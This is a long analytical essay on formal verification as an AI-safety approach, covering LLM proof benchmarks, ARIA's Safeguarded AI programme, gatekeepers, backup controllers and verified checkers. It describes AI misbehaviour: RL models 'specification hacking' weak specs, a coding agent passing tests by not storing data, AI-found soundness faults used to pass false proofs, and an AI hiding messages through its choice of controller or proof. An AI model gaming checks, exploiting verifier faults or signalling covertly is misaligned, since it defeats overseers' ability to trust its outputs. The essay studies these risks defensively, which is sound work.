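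Tegmark and Omohundro also make the stronger claim that proof is the only route to guaranteed control. A computer has a finite number of states, so by Gödel's completeness theorem, if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI might find. The argument is sound for a computer that matches its formal description, but it guarantees only that a proof exists if the system is safe. The shortest proof could be far too long to write down, so a system may be safe even though nobody can prove it.

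They suggest starting with problems that have clear specifications, such as proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Most of the evidence since then has come from security software and small programming tasks.

### How often models succeed

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications in three languages and removed those that failed quality checks. They then gave tasks to nine language models that had no special training. Each model had five attempts at a task (ten for a particularly hard group) and received the error messages after each failure.

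| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus, for programs in Rust | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Tegmark quotes the figures in the last column. These fairly measure what the method can do, since a user can run all nine models and keep any program that passes the check. But a user with only one model should expect the lower figures. The language with the highest success rate is one of the two that depend on a large solver.

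Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the success rate fell as solutions got longer. On 62 tasks involving arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography relies on, at least one model succeeded on 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus. The models generally wrote plausible programs and had more trouble with the proofs.

Models did better when they only had to prove an existing Dafny program correct. On an older set of 782 such tasks, the best success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1, and 96% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the seven models tested.

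Scores have risen a great deal since 2025. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 96 of 100 software verification tasks in Lean, and all 100 when it worked within a framework designed for writing proofs. The score with the framework was 89 under a stricter rule that excludes proofs that use certain additional axioms. This set of tasks is far smaller than the 2025 benchmark, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

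AI also saves experts time on larger projects. The computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified a safety checker for Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains, with Claude's help (Lean, 2026). The work came to 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies.

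### Proofs about software already in use

The largest project so far, which Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced in October 2026, started from 123 existing open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, which are small test programs that pass their input to some of a library's functions. The proofs show that each compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB.

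The guarantee applies to programs with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, running on a formal model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. It doesn't cover functions that the entry points never use. The 123 libraries include only the successes, and Anthropic is also releasing specifications for other targets that Claude could not prove.

The restriction to RISC-V matters because most servers and personal computers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. The restriction may not last long. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof about the behaviour of a complete Linux program compiled for x86. Like Anthropic's proofs, it is about the machine code itself, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct.

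The usual comparison for such work is the seL4 microkernel, whose verification took 20 person-years according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). OpenNET reports that Claude's proofs run to about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions.

| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 8,700 lines of C | 239 test programs for 123 libraries |
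| What the proof establishes | The code does exactly what its specification requires | The program exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion |
| Length of the proof | 200,000 lines | 180 million lines |
| Time | 20 person-years of work | A few weeks |

The difference in effort is large, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 team had to write a full description of what the kernel should do. Anthropic could generate its specifications from existing tests, because "doesn't crash" means much the same thing for every program. A program that returned an empty list for every input would meet that specification. The last row also compares people's working time with elapsed time, during which many copies of an AI can work in parallel. The project shows that writing proofs now takes little effort, but not that writing a specification like seL4's does.

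Other results are closer in depth to seL4. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, matches the published standard. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes similar proofs, written with help from AI agents, for two standard cryptographic algorithms in Microsoft's library. Cryptography suits the method because experts have already written down exactly what each algorithm should compute.

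The Signal proofs by Chaudhuri and colleagues go further, establishing, for example, that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages. A person guided the AI agent that wrote the specifications, and the other agents' proofs counted only if Lean's kernel checked them against the approved specifications.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

The main objection to this is that a valid proof is worth little if the specification is empty, weak or mistaken, and such specifications can look reasonable. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. A compression program needs this property, but a program that leaves the data unchanged in both directions has it too.

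Bursuc and colleagues inspected five successful programs for each language and each source of tasks. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So in roughly a quarter of these successes, the AI had solved a different problem from the intended one. The sample was small, and the fault lay with the benchmark, because a trivial answer is correct when the specification allows it.

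Training can make a model exploit such weaknesses. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Tan (2026) trained models to write Dafny programs by rewarding them when the verifier accepted the result. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the gain came from "specification hacking", in which the models exploited weak specifications instead of writing the intended program. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work using the verifier's feedback. In this second run, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs differ in several ways, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result came from hacking.

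Errors are more common when an AI also writes the specification. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) collects several measurements. In one study, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of the translations as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. In another, leading AI systems wrote formal models of real software, which scored near 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the actual code. When researchers asked Claude to describe how a particular database keeps its copies consistent, it essentially returned the specification from the original academic paper, which had little to do with that database's code.

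One of their examples shows how a false claim can become provable. A test deliberately included the mistaken step "3^*x* = 5, so 3^(*x*+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The AI translated the step into Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the "if" part is never true. The whole statement therefore holds for every *x*, and a checker would correctly accept a proof of it.

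Most of these figures come from mathematics or from models of complicated systems, and they describe specifications that no person had reviewed, so they don't give an error rate for a careful engineer specifying a sorting function. But they show that an untrusted AI shouldn't have final approval over its own specification. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement. The specification is part of the trusted base, so if the AI controls it, the guarantee depends on trusting the AI.

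Tests have the same weakness. Lorica mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for many different things.

### Ways to check a specification

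Intent formalization means turning an informal request into a formal specification that matches what the person wanted. An AI can help without the person having to read any logic. It could draft several specifications, find an input for which they require different outputs, and ask the person which output is right. In the sorting example, it might ask whether [3, 1, 3] should become [1, 3] or [1, 3, 3] to learn whether the person wants duplicates removed.

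A mutation test checks whether a specification is strong enough to catch mistakes. Engineers take a correct program, break it on purpose, and see whether the broken version still meets the specification. They might make the sorting program drop its last number, skip duplicates or return nothing. If the specification requires only an ordered output, all three broken versions pass, which shows that the specification is too weak. Engineers should also confirm that the specification accepts known correct answers, in case it is too strict, and that at least one input satisfies the preconditions. The last check would have caught the error about 3^*x*.

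Like other testing, these methods find only the mistakes that someone thinks to test for. But a specification is often much shorter than the program, so there are fewer places to look for mistakes. A second language model can also review the specification, but Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of AI-written specifications in Verus in which such reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

Ordinary tests are still useful after a program's proof has passed. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that writes verified solutions to programming-contest problems. Its developers also converted the solutions into Python and ran them against the contest's original tests. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), researchers had AI agents write security software and treated the agents as unreliable. Besides requiring proofs, they compared the code's output with official test results and checked that it could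 communicate with established programs such as OpenSSL. They also tested whether the code's running time depends on secret data, since an attacker may be able to work out a key from small timing differences.

When the proof concerns a simplified model of a program, someone also has to confirm that the model matches the code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating the code by fixed rules instead of relying on an AI's reading of it. A less demanding check, differential fuzzing, runs the model and the program on the same generated inputs and compares the results. Proofs about machine code avoid translating source code, but they still need an accurate description of the processor.

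A person ultimately has to read the specification. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) describes a division of labour in which people write the specifications and AI agents can write the proofs. One example comes from a cryptography library that stores each large number in five parts. The code is optimized for speed, and its correctness is hard to judge by reading it. The specification only needs to state that the output equals the input modulo a fixed prime, and that the output and each of its parts stay within set limits. Tegmark's group is also building tools that list every axiom and unfinished proof a project relies on, so that reviewers know what they are trusting.

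Human review becomes harder as projects grow. At 100 lines an hour, one careful reader would need 260 hours to read the 26,000 lines that people have to trust in the Signal project. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to help people write complete specifications, and it could certainly point out gaps. But reviewers still need to understand each requirement they approve, which will be difficult when the software's purpose is less clear than sorting a list or encrypting a message.

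## Checking plans and controllers that act on the physical world

The correctness of a sorting program depends only on the program and the computer, but the safety of a battery controller also depends on the battery, so proving the controller safe requires a world model.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of ARIA's programme of the same name, gives a sample specification for an AI controller. The probability that someone comes to harm when the controller runs, but would not have if it had done nothing, must be below 1 in 10,000. Checking this requires a model that covers both cases. The model becomes part of the trusted base, so Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit it, which means it has to be in a language they can read.

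### A certificate for the battery

In a simplified version of the grid battery example, the meter has no errors. In each time step, the controller picks an amount of energy *a* to add, from −5 MWh (discharging) to 5 MWh. Losses and unplanned demand then change the charge by a further amount *d*, which can be anything from −1 to 1 MWh in the world model. If the battery starts the step with charge *s*, it ends with *s* + *a* + *d*. The specification requires the charge to stay between 10 and 90 MWh.

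The controller has to choose *a* before it can know *d*, so its choice must work for every *d* the model allows. The worst cases are the two extremes:

*s* + *a* − 1 ≥ 10, so *a* must be at least 11 − *s*

*s* + *a* + 1 ≤ 90, so *a* must be at most 89 − *s*

While the charge is in range, some action always meets both conditions. At a charge of 10 the controller has to add between 1 and 5, at 90 it has to remove between 1 and 5, and from 16 to 84 it can follow any request from the grid. If the charge starts in range and the controller always meets both conditions, the charge is still in range after one step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the charge stays in range for as long as the battery runs.

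The interval from 10 to 90 is therefore the whole certificate. An untrusted AI could design a controller by any method and hand it over with those two numbers. Without running any simulations, the checker could then confirm that the starting charge lies in the interval, that every charge in the interval is acceptable, and that no step the model allows leads out of it.

Now suppose the cells wear out and *d* can reach −3. The charge is at 10 and the controller adds 1, the least it may add:

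10 + 1 − 3 = 8

The battery has left its safe range, but the proof is still correct. It shows only that the charge stays in range if *d* stays between −1 and 1. Running the checker again would not reveal the problem, because the checker works only with the model.

Engineers who knew about the wear could allow *d* to range from −3 to 3, which changes the limits to 13 − *s* and 87 − *s*, and the proof would hold again. But they can't keep widening the range indefinitely. If the model allows a loss of 6 MWh in every step, no controller can pass, since even one that always charges at the full rate could lose 1 MWh per step. A real battery might lose 6 MWh once a year and never in two consecutive steps. To use that fact, the engineers would have to write it into the model and be sure it was true.

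### Certificates that people cannot write by hand

A little algebra was enough to find the numbers 10 and 90, but nobody could do the same by hand for a power grid controlled by a neural network. For such cases, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, proposes neural certificates, which developers train instead of writing by hand.

The function *B*(*s*) = |*s* − 50| − 40 is zero or negative exactly when the charge is in the interval from 10 to 90. The checker has to prove that whenever *B* is zero or negative before a step, it is zero or negative afterwards, for every disturbance the model allows. Engineers call a function with this property a barrier function. In a neural certificate, *B* is itself a neural network that developers train to have the property. Training doesn't guarantee the property in every state, so the checker still has to prove it, which it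 can do with the same kinds of bounds that verification tools compute for other small networks. If the controller is also a network, the tool has to bound the two together.

Another kind of certificate puts an upper limit on the probability that a system ever reaches an unsafe state. It is a function *V* that is never negative, equals at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never increases on average from one step to the next. The probability is at most the value of *V* at the start, so if that value is 0.001, the chance is at most one in a thousand. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale, and Dalrymple wants the programme's proof language to accept supermartingales alongside barrier functions and several other forms of evidence.

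### The Open Agency Architecture

Before joining ARIA, Dalrymple had sketched a more ambitious plan, the Open Agency Architecture. It addresses how people could use an AI much more intelligent than themselves when they have no way to judge what it tells them. In outline:

1. People write a world model, mostly by consolidating existing science, and a formal specification of what must not happen. AI assistants help, but none that are smarter than people.
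2. A far more powerful AI, which has no direct access to the world, looks for a plan that meets the specification in the model.
3. People examine the result and decide whether to deploy it.
4. The deployed agent hands out most tasks to narrower agents, which run for much shorter periods.

The second step would be reckless if people had to evaluate the AI's reasons for its plan, since a superintelligence might be able to argue convincingly for anything. Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, therefore requires the AI to submit its plan as "a much smaller policy network". The only argument people accept for the plan is a proof that this network, combined with the world model, satisfies the specification. The proof makes no claims about what people ought to want, because they settle those questions earlier, while drafting the specification.

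In this arrangement, a large AI produces a small policy network and the proof concerns only the small one, so the difficulty of reasoning about billions of weights doesn't rule out the plan. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are intractable, but says nobody needs a proof about them. The policy network must be small enough to verify and still good enough to be worth deploying, and nobody has shown that a network can be both for a task as large as the ones Dalrymple had in mind.

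The plan also calls for a world model with few assumptions about human behaviour. With a detailed model of how people respond to language, the search might find a policy that works by persuading them. If the model allows for people reacting in almost any way, a policy can't pass the check by relying on a particular reaction.

If the search finds no proof, the network stays in the box, an outcome Dalrymple describes as a flop rather than a catastrophe. Dalrymple called the architecture more a research agenda than an engineering plan and gave it about a 30% chance of working in time.

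### The gatekeeper

The 2024 thesis turned this idea into a workflow that starts from an existing frontier model. Developers make several copies of the model and train each for a different job:

1. Some copies, limited to roughly human ability, help experts write the world model and the safety specification. They discuss risks with the experts, extract equations from scientific papers and fit models to data. Each proposed change goes into a version-control system, where people review it as programmers review code.
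2. Another copy, which may be far more capable than any person, goes through a modified form of reinforcement learning that turns it into a controller that is easy to verify. Developers may also shrink it.
3. A further copy searches for a certificate that, for every starting condition *C* in a family *I*, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most some agreed percentage.
4. A checker, itself formally verified, confirms or rejects the certificate.
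5. If the certificate is valid, the operators deploy the controller. If the search instead finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, that situation becomes new training data.

The AI systems that may be superhuman are used only in steps 2 and 3, where the checker in step 4 can catch their mistakes. The checker can't catch errors in the world model from step 1, which become part of the trusted base unless a reviewer notices them. Dalrymple therefore limits the ability of the copies that work on step 1.

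In this version the controller is checked once, before deployment, and the certificate has to cover everything the controller will do in the field. That is hard to prove if the controller is a neural network. The thesis also describes a second option, in which the deployed system includes a fast verifier that checks each action as the controller proposes it.

### Keeping a way back

The second option relies on a black-box simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller that may be an untrusted AI with a simple backup controller whose only job is to bring the system to a safe state. The gatekeeper that checked a language model's battery settings every minute worked this way. It allowed a setting only if the backup controller could still keep the charge in range afterwards.

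"Black-box" means that nobody has to know how the advanced controller works. The verifier only has to look one or two steps ahead, because the backup can recover the system from there. Andrew Dickson, the critic of formal verification who raised the example of the Mars lander, objects that guarantees about the physical world will hold only over short periods. Ammann accepts that this may be so, but replies that short guarantees are often enough, because with this design a chain of them can keep a system safe for as long as it runs.

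The drawback is that someone has to build the backup, and it isn't obvious what a safe state would be for an AI that manages a national supply chain.

Operators can also limit how long a controller runs before someone verifies it again. The 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI suggests deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes a new check. In the Open Agency Architecture, the top-level agent runs for a matter of days, and people then decide whether to redeploy it. Its training reward depends only on what happens before the time limit, which is meant to leave it no reason to prevent its own shutdown. Training can still instil the wrong goal, so Dalrymple also relies on formal verification to rule out a policy that has acquired one.

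Both methods depend on the world model being correct, so a run-time monitor compares what happens with what the model allows. Suppose the battery's charge is 52, the controller adds nothing, and the next reading is 49. Then *d* was −3, which the model rules out. No harm has occurred, but the proof no longer applies, so the monitor can switch to a backup controller that keeps the charge near 50 until engineers find the cause.

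However, if the first abnormal loss happens when the charge is at 10, the monitor detects it only after the charge has dropped to 8. Monitoring works best when the monitor can detect departures from the model before they cause harm, or when the system keeps a safety margin. The backup's proof must also rest on weaker assumptions than the main controller's proof. Otherwise, the same departure from the model that triggered the monitor would invalidate the backup's guarantee.

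### An experiment with untrusted language models

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, tried out this division of labour on a simulated household battery, using real records of electricity use. Normally a conventional optimization program, the solver, picks every action. It is reliable, but on large problems it is slow. The researchers let an AI draft several actions at a time:

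1. The AI proposes the next four actions.
2. A trusted verifier simulates them in order and discards the first action that would break a constraint, along with all those after it.
3. A second test estimates how much the remaining actions will cost in the long run and shortens the draft if it is too expensive.
4. The system carries out whatever is left. If nothing is left, the solver chooses the next action, and the verifier checks that too.

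The experiments tested six language models with no training for the task, each for 50 episodes of 24 steps. Extra cost is measured against the cost of using the solver at every step.

| Model | Episodes with a violation, unchecked | Extra cost, unchecked | Extra cost, checked | Reduction in solver use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% | 42% | 6.8% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 35% | 6.1% | 70% |
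| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 35% | 3.2% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0% | 36% | 9.4% | 62% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 100% | not meaningful | 2.0% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 98% | not meaningful | 3.2% | 67% |

With the check in place, no model caused a violation. The tests also included an adversary that knew exactly how the verifier worked and planned every step to break a constraint. It succeeded in every episode without the check and in none with it. When the check was on, the adversary's only effect was that the solver had to do all the work.

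The zeros follow from the design, which combines an exact check with a safe fallback. The experiment instead measured how useful an untrusted AI can be under this design. On a harder problem, deciding which power stations to run over 48 time steps, drafts from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model made the system 2.96 times as fast on average, at an extra cost of 2.1%. A simple rule that proposed leaving the power stations as they were made it 1.79 times as fast.

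In this design, developers trained the cost estimate on data, but the safety test is exact. A bad cost estimate wastes money but can't cause a violation. Zhou and colleagues use a simple case to show why the safety test should be exact. If a learned score with a small error decided which actions are safe, an action just beyond the limit could pass. The kind of gatekeeper Bengio proposes, which uses a neural network to estimate the probability of harm, has to deal with that problem.

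The verifier needs a function that gives the battery's next state, and Zhou and colleagues assume this function is known. Their experiment therefore gives no evidence about a battery that behaves differently from its model, as in the example where the charge fell to 8.

### The dispute over world models

Dickson doubts that anyone can write good enough models for the threats that matter, and expects only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain" ones. Ammann answers that a model can be sound without being exact. This works for the battery, but the two disagree about how far it extends. Two more specific objections show the disagreement most clearly.

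The first concerns initial conditions. Dickson says that predicting what a physical system will do requires detailed and complete data about its present state, and such data are far out of reach for systems that involve people. For example, researchers at Google spent years mapping about one millionth of a human brain.

Ammann replies that only exact predictions require complete data. The battery proof supports this, because it covers every starting charge from 10 to 90. The proof can also easily be adapted to an imperfect meter. If the reading may be off by up to 0.5, the proof still works after replacing 11 and 89 in the controller's limits with 11.5 and 88.5. The engineers need to know the meter's maximum error, but not the actual charge.

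This answer fails for systems in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones, since a sound model would soon have to allow almost any outcome. The programme's 2024 thesis lists criteria for a suitable application, including a solid scientific understanding, no great difficulty in making measurements, and behaviour that is "not swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions". Ammann also excludes chaotic systems and systems that depend on individual people's actions. Dickson's objection is correct about a large class of systems, and Dalrymple and Ammann don't propose to use the method for them.

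The second objection is about complexity, and both sides use synthetic DNA as their example. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dickson takes this to require a model of what a new virus does to a person, which would mean simulating a whole human body over years. Ammann proposes a much cruder test. A virus has to get into human cells, so one could model only whether any protein it can make, paired with any protein on the surface of human cells, would let it in. This requires modelling a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body. Because the test is a sound overapproximation, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

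The proposal shows how much a good abstraction can shrink a problem. But people would have to trust that a sequence that fails this test for cell entry can't do harm some other way. Dickson mentions that gene-editing tools could insert a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Ammann offers the proposal as an illustration and says it is too hard for current technology.

Omohundro, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposes instead that the machine make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The proof then has to show that the machine never makes anything that isn't on the list. This is a claim about hardware and software, so it needs no model of the human body. The board still has to judge the biology. Where a list of approved actions is practical, this approach seems more promising, although it doesn't try to certify anything new.

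Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system. The 2026 thesis still treats this as an open problem. It says a regulator who accepts a certificate needs good reason to think it belongs to the system in question.

In the same comments, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that guarantees are important. Hatfield-Dodds calls the whole agenda "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This point is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is.

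The complaint about feasibility and importance is harder to answer. Ammann says the approach is unsuitable for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. The case for its importance is therefore indirect. Guarantees for power grids, water supplies and software would leave a dangerous AI, or a person using one, with fewer ways to do damage. That is a reasonable goal, but it is much less than a guarantee about the AI systems most people use.

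### How the programme changed course

Safeguarded AI began with £59 million and a plan to provide such a demonstration. Its 2024 thesis called for an AI system that would outperform existing operations in at least one narrow field, with proved limits on risk. The field had to be one where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, and balancing an electricity grid was one candidate. The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train verifiable controllers, and applications.

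Dalrymple also had a larger political aim. He hoped that if the demonstrations convinced scientists around the world that guarantees were practical, the leading AI developers might agree to use their most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers. In the thesis's simple game-theoretic model of that choice, the agreement is attractive only if the restricted period lasts less than about 15 years and the gatekeeper systems deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

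The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) announced two of the nine British projects that ARIA chose for the first phase of applications. One of the nine teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, describes how the agency changed its plan that November, cancelling the machine-learning competition shortly before applications closed. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so it no longer made sense to pay a special team to develop abilities that general models would soon have. The programme would instead build a broader set of tools for those models to use. Dalrymple's preferred first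 demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of physical applications as well. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that the most dangerous AI might never become openly available, and rapid progress had shown this to be false. This affects the gatekeeper idea itself, because a gatekeeper protects nobody from an AI that other people run without one. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Ammann became programme director.

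Under Ammann's thesis of May 2026, which combines these changes, the £18 million once intended for machine learning goes to the tools, and cybersecurity becomes the first area of application. The thesis also states that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI instead. By November 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

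The programme, which will end in 2027, has moved from problems that need a model of the physical world to problems where a model of the computer is often enough. The published reasons for the change do not include that a world model proved impossible to write. The design for physical systems remains in the new thesis as a main controller, a monitor and a backup, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. Ammann plans to return to physical systems as the tools improve, and lists a further round of applications in 2027 as one of the programme's open questions.

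## What artifact checking still assumes about the AI

Verified programs, gatekeepers and the battery experiment with untrusted language models all rest on the claim that a safety argument should need no assumptions about the AI if a sound checker approves every output before it takes effect.

### An AI that may do anything

Moon and Varshney give the strongest formal version of this claim. They verify the software that carries out an AI agent's actions and treat the AI as a source of arbitrary actions. In Dafny, they represent the AI as a procedure with no code, so the verifier must account for every action it could return.

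At each step, the software is in some state *s* and receives an action *a* from a fixed set. It produces an event *e*, such as reading a file, and moves to a new state *s*′. If it refuses the action, *e* is an event with no effect. A policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) is true when the step is acceptable. The theorem connects an abstract model of what the software should do with a detailed model of what it does, and it has two assumptions:

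1. In the abstract model, every step satisfies the policy, whatever actions arrive.
2. The two models start in matching states. For every step the detailed model then takes, the abstract model can take one with the same action, a matching event and a matching new state. If the abstract step is acceptable, so is the detailed one.

Every step of the detailed model therefore satisfies the policy, however the AI chooses its actions. By the second assumption, any run of the detailed model has a matching run of the abstract model, built step by step with the same actions. Every step of the abstract run is acceptable by the first assumption, so every step of the detailed run is too.

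Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents. The agent has four kinds of action. It may read files only inside one folder, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the program in under three seconds. The guarantee is strong because the set of actions is narrow. If "run any command" were permitted, the theorem would still hold but would rule out very little.

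Applying the result to real software also requires assuming that everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the modelled interface, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. The theorem would not cover an operating system fault that let the agent bypass the interface. The policy also can't refer to what the AI's words mean, so an agent could read a permitted file and lie to its user about the contents without violating the policy. The method therefore can't verify truthfulness or resistance to manipulation.

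Moon and Varshney say that their guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. That is true of the theorem, but a more capable AI may be better at making the theorem's assumptions false. For example, a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a billion runs hardly matters unless an AI is searching for it.

### A checker that an AI tries to fool

A language model can safely serve as what *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates" only as long as the checker rejects the faulty ones.

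For years, people found very few soundness faults in Lean's checkers. Breitner, who works on Lean, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. The Lean Language Reference's July release note, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), credits the discovery of one fault to a person working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Less than three weeks later, the Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed five soundness faults in the kernel, including that one. Two of the five affected even the recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs, unless the user also ran an external checker. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), a later version fixed three more faults that OpenAI had reported after adversarial testing by AI.

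The usual defence against a faulty checker is to run several independent ones, so that a false proof has to get past all of them. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a checker written by a different programmer in a different language, accepted it. De Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the two programs had unrelated faults and the proof exploited both. Nanoda's fault had already been fixed, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because that part of its code was ported from the kernel.

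De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct faults. I would say, more cautiously, that it works less well against a search for faults than against accidents.

Suppose three checkers each have a 1% chance of accepting a randomly chosen false proof, and their faults are unrelated. The chance that all three accept it is one in a million. But an AI that searches for false proofs needs to find only one that all three accept, and the calculation doesn't rule out that such a proof exists.

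A better defence is to verify the checker itself. In October, Lean added a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision (de Moura, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, 2026). The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a mathematical model built from sets, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction. It checks Lean's main mathematics library in about 100 seconds and uses fewer instructions than the official kernel. Mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November.

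Consistency of the logic is enough to make proofs of many safety claims reliable. Suppose someone proves that a program never breaks a rule. If the program could break the rule, some finite run would show it, and anyone could prove the violation by working through that run. The logic would then prove both a statement and its opposite. So if the logic is consistent, the safety claim is true of the program as modelled.

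Relying on con-leche still requires trusting the official Lean kernel, which checked con-leche's own proof. That proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Faults could remain in the compiler and in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that automated testing of a verified program for ZIP archives exposed a memory fault in Lean's runtime, which the program's proof did not cover. To guard against such faults, Lean now also includes a version of con-leche written in another language, Rust, with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm.

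Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked. This is somewhat reassuring, but artifact checking was supposed to remove the need for evidence about the AI's behaviour. Strong checkers also help only if people run them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. AI-generated code needs extra tests before "checked in Lean" means much, and in many of these cases nobody had yet run them systematically.

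### Messages in the choice of an artifact

Even a perfect checker usually leaves the AI some choice about which passing artifact to produce. If 1,024 controllers would pass, the AI can convey 10 bits of information by choosing one, because 2^10 = 1,024. A hundred such choices carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text. The message might influence a person who studies the controllers, or reach another AI.

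The choice of controller can do harm even if it carries no message. Suppose one of the 1,024 controllers is dangerous in a way the specification doesn't cover. A supplier choosing at random would pick it about 0.1% of the time, while a hostile AI that recognized the danger could pick it every time.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give the one right answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where requiring uniqueness is too strict, Ammann would accept a limit on how much information the AI's choice of answer can convey. A limit of 16 acceptable answers, for example, would allow 4 bits.

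One commenter on the post asks what fraction of economically valuable work would allow proofs of both correctness and uniqueness. The fraction may be small. A list of numbers has only one correctly sorted version, but infinitely many programs can sort it correctly. Engineers could make the answer unique with a tie-breaking rule, such as accepting only the shortest program that meets the specification, and the alphabetically first if several are equally short. The AI would then have to prove that no shorter program works, which is usually much harder than proving that one program does.

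A model can also send a message through its choice of proof. In the greatest-common-divisor example, 53 was the only correct answer, but a model could support it with the coefficients 4 and −5 instead of 1 and −1, since 4 × 212 − 5 × 159 is also 53. There are infinitely many such pairs. To keep the limit at one bit, the gatekeeper has to destroy the certificate after checking it and release only the answer.

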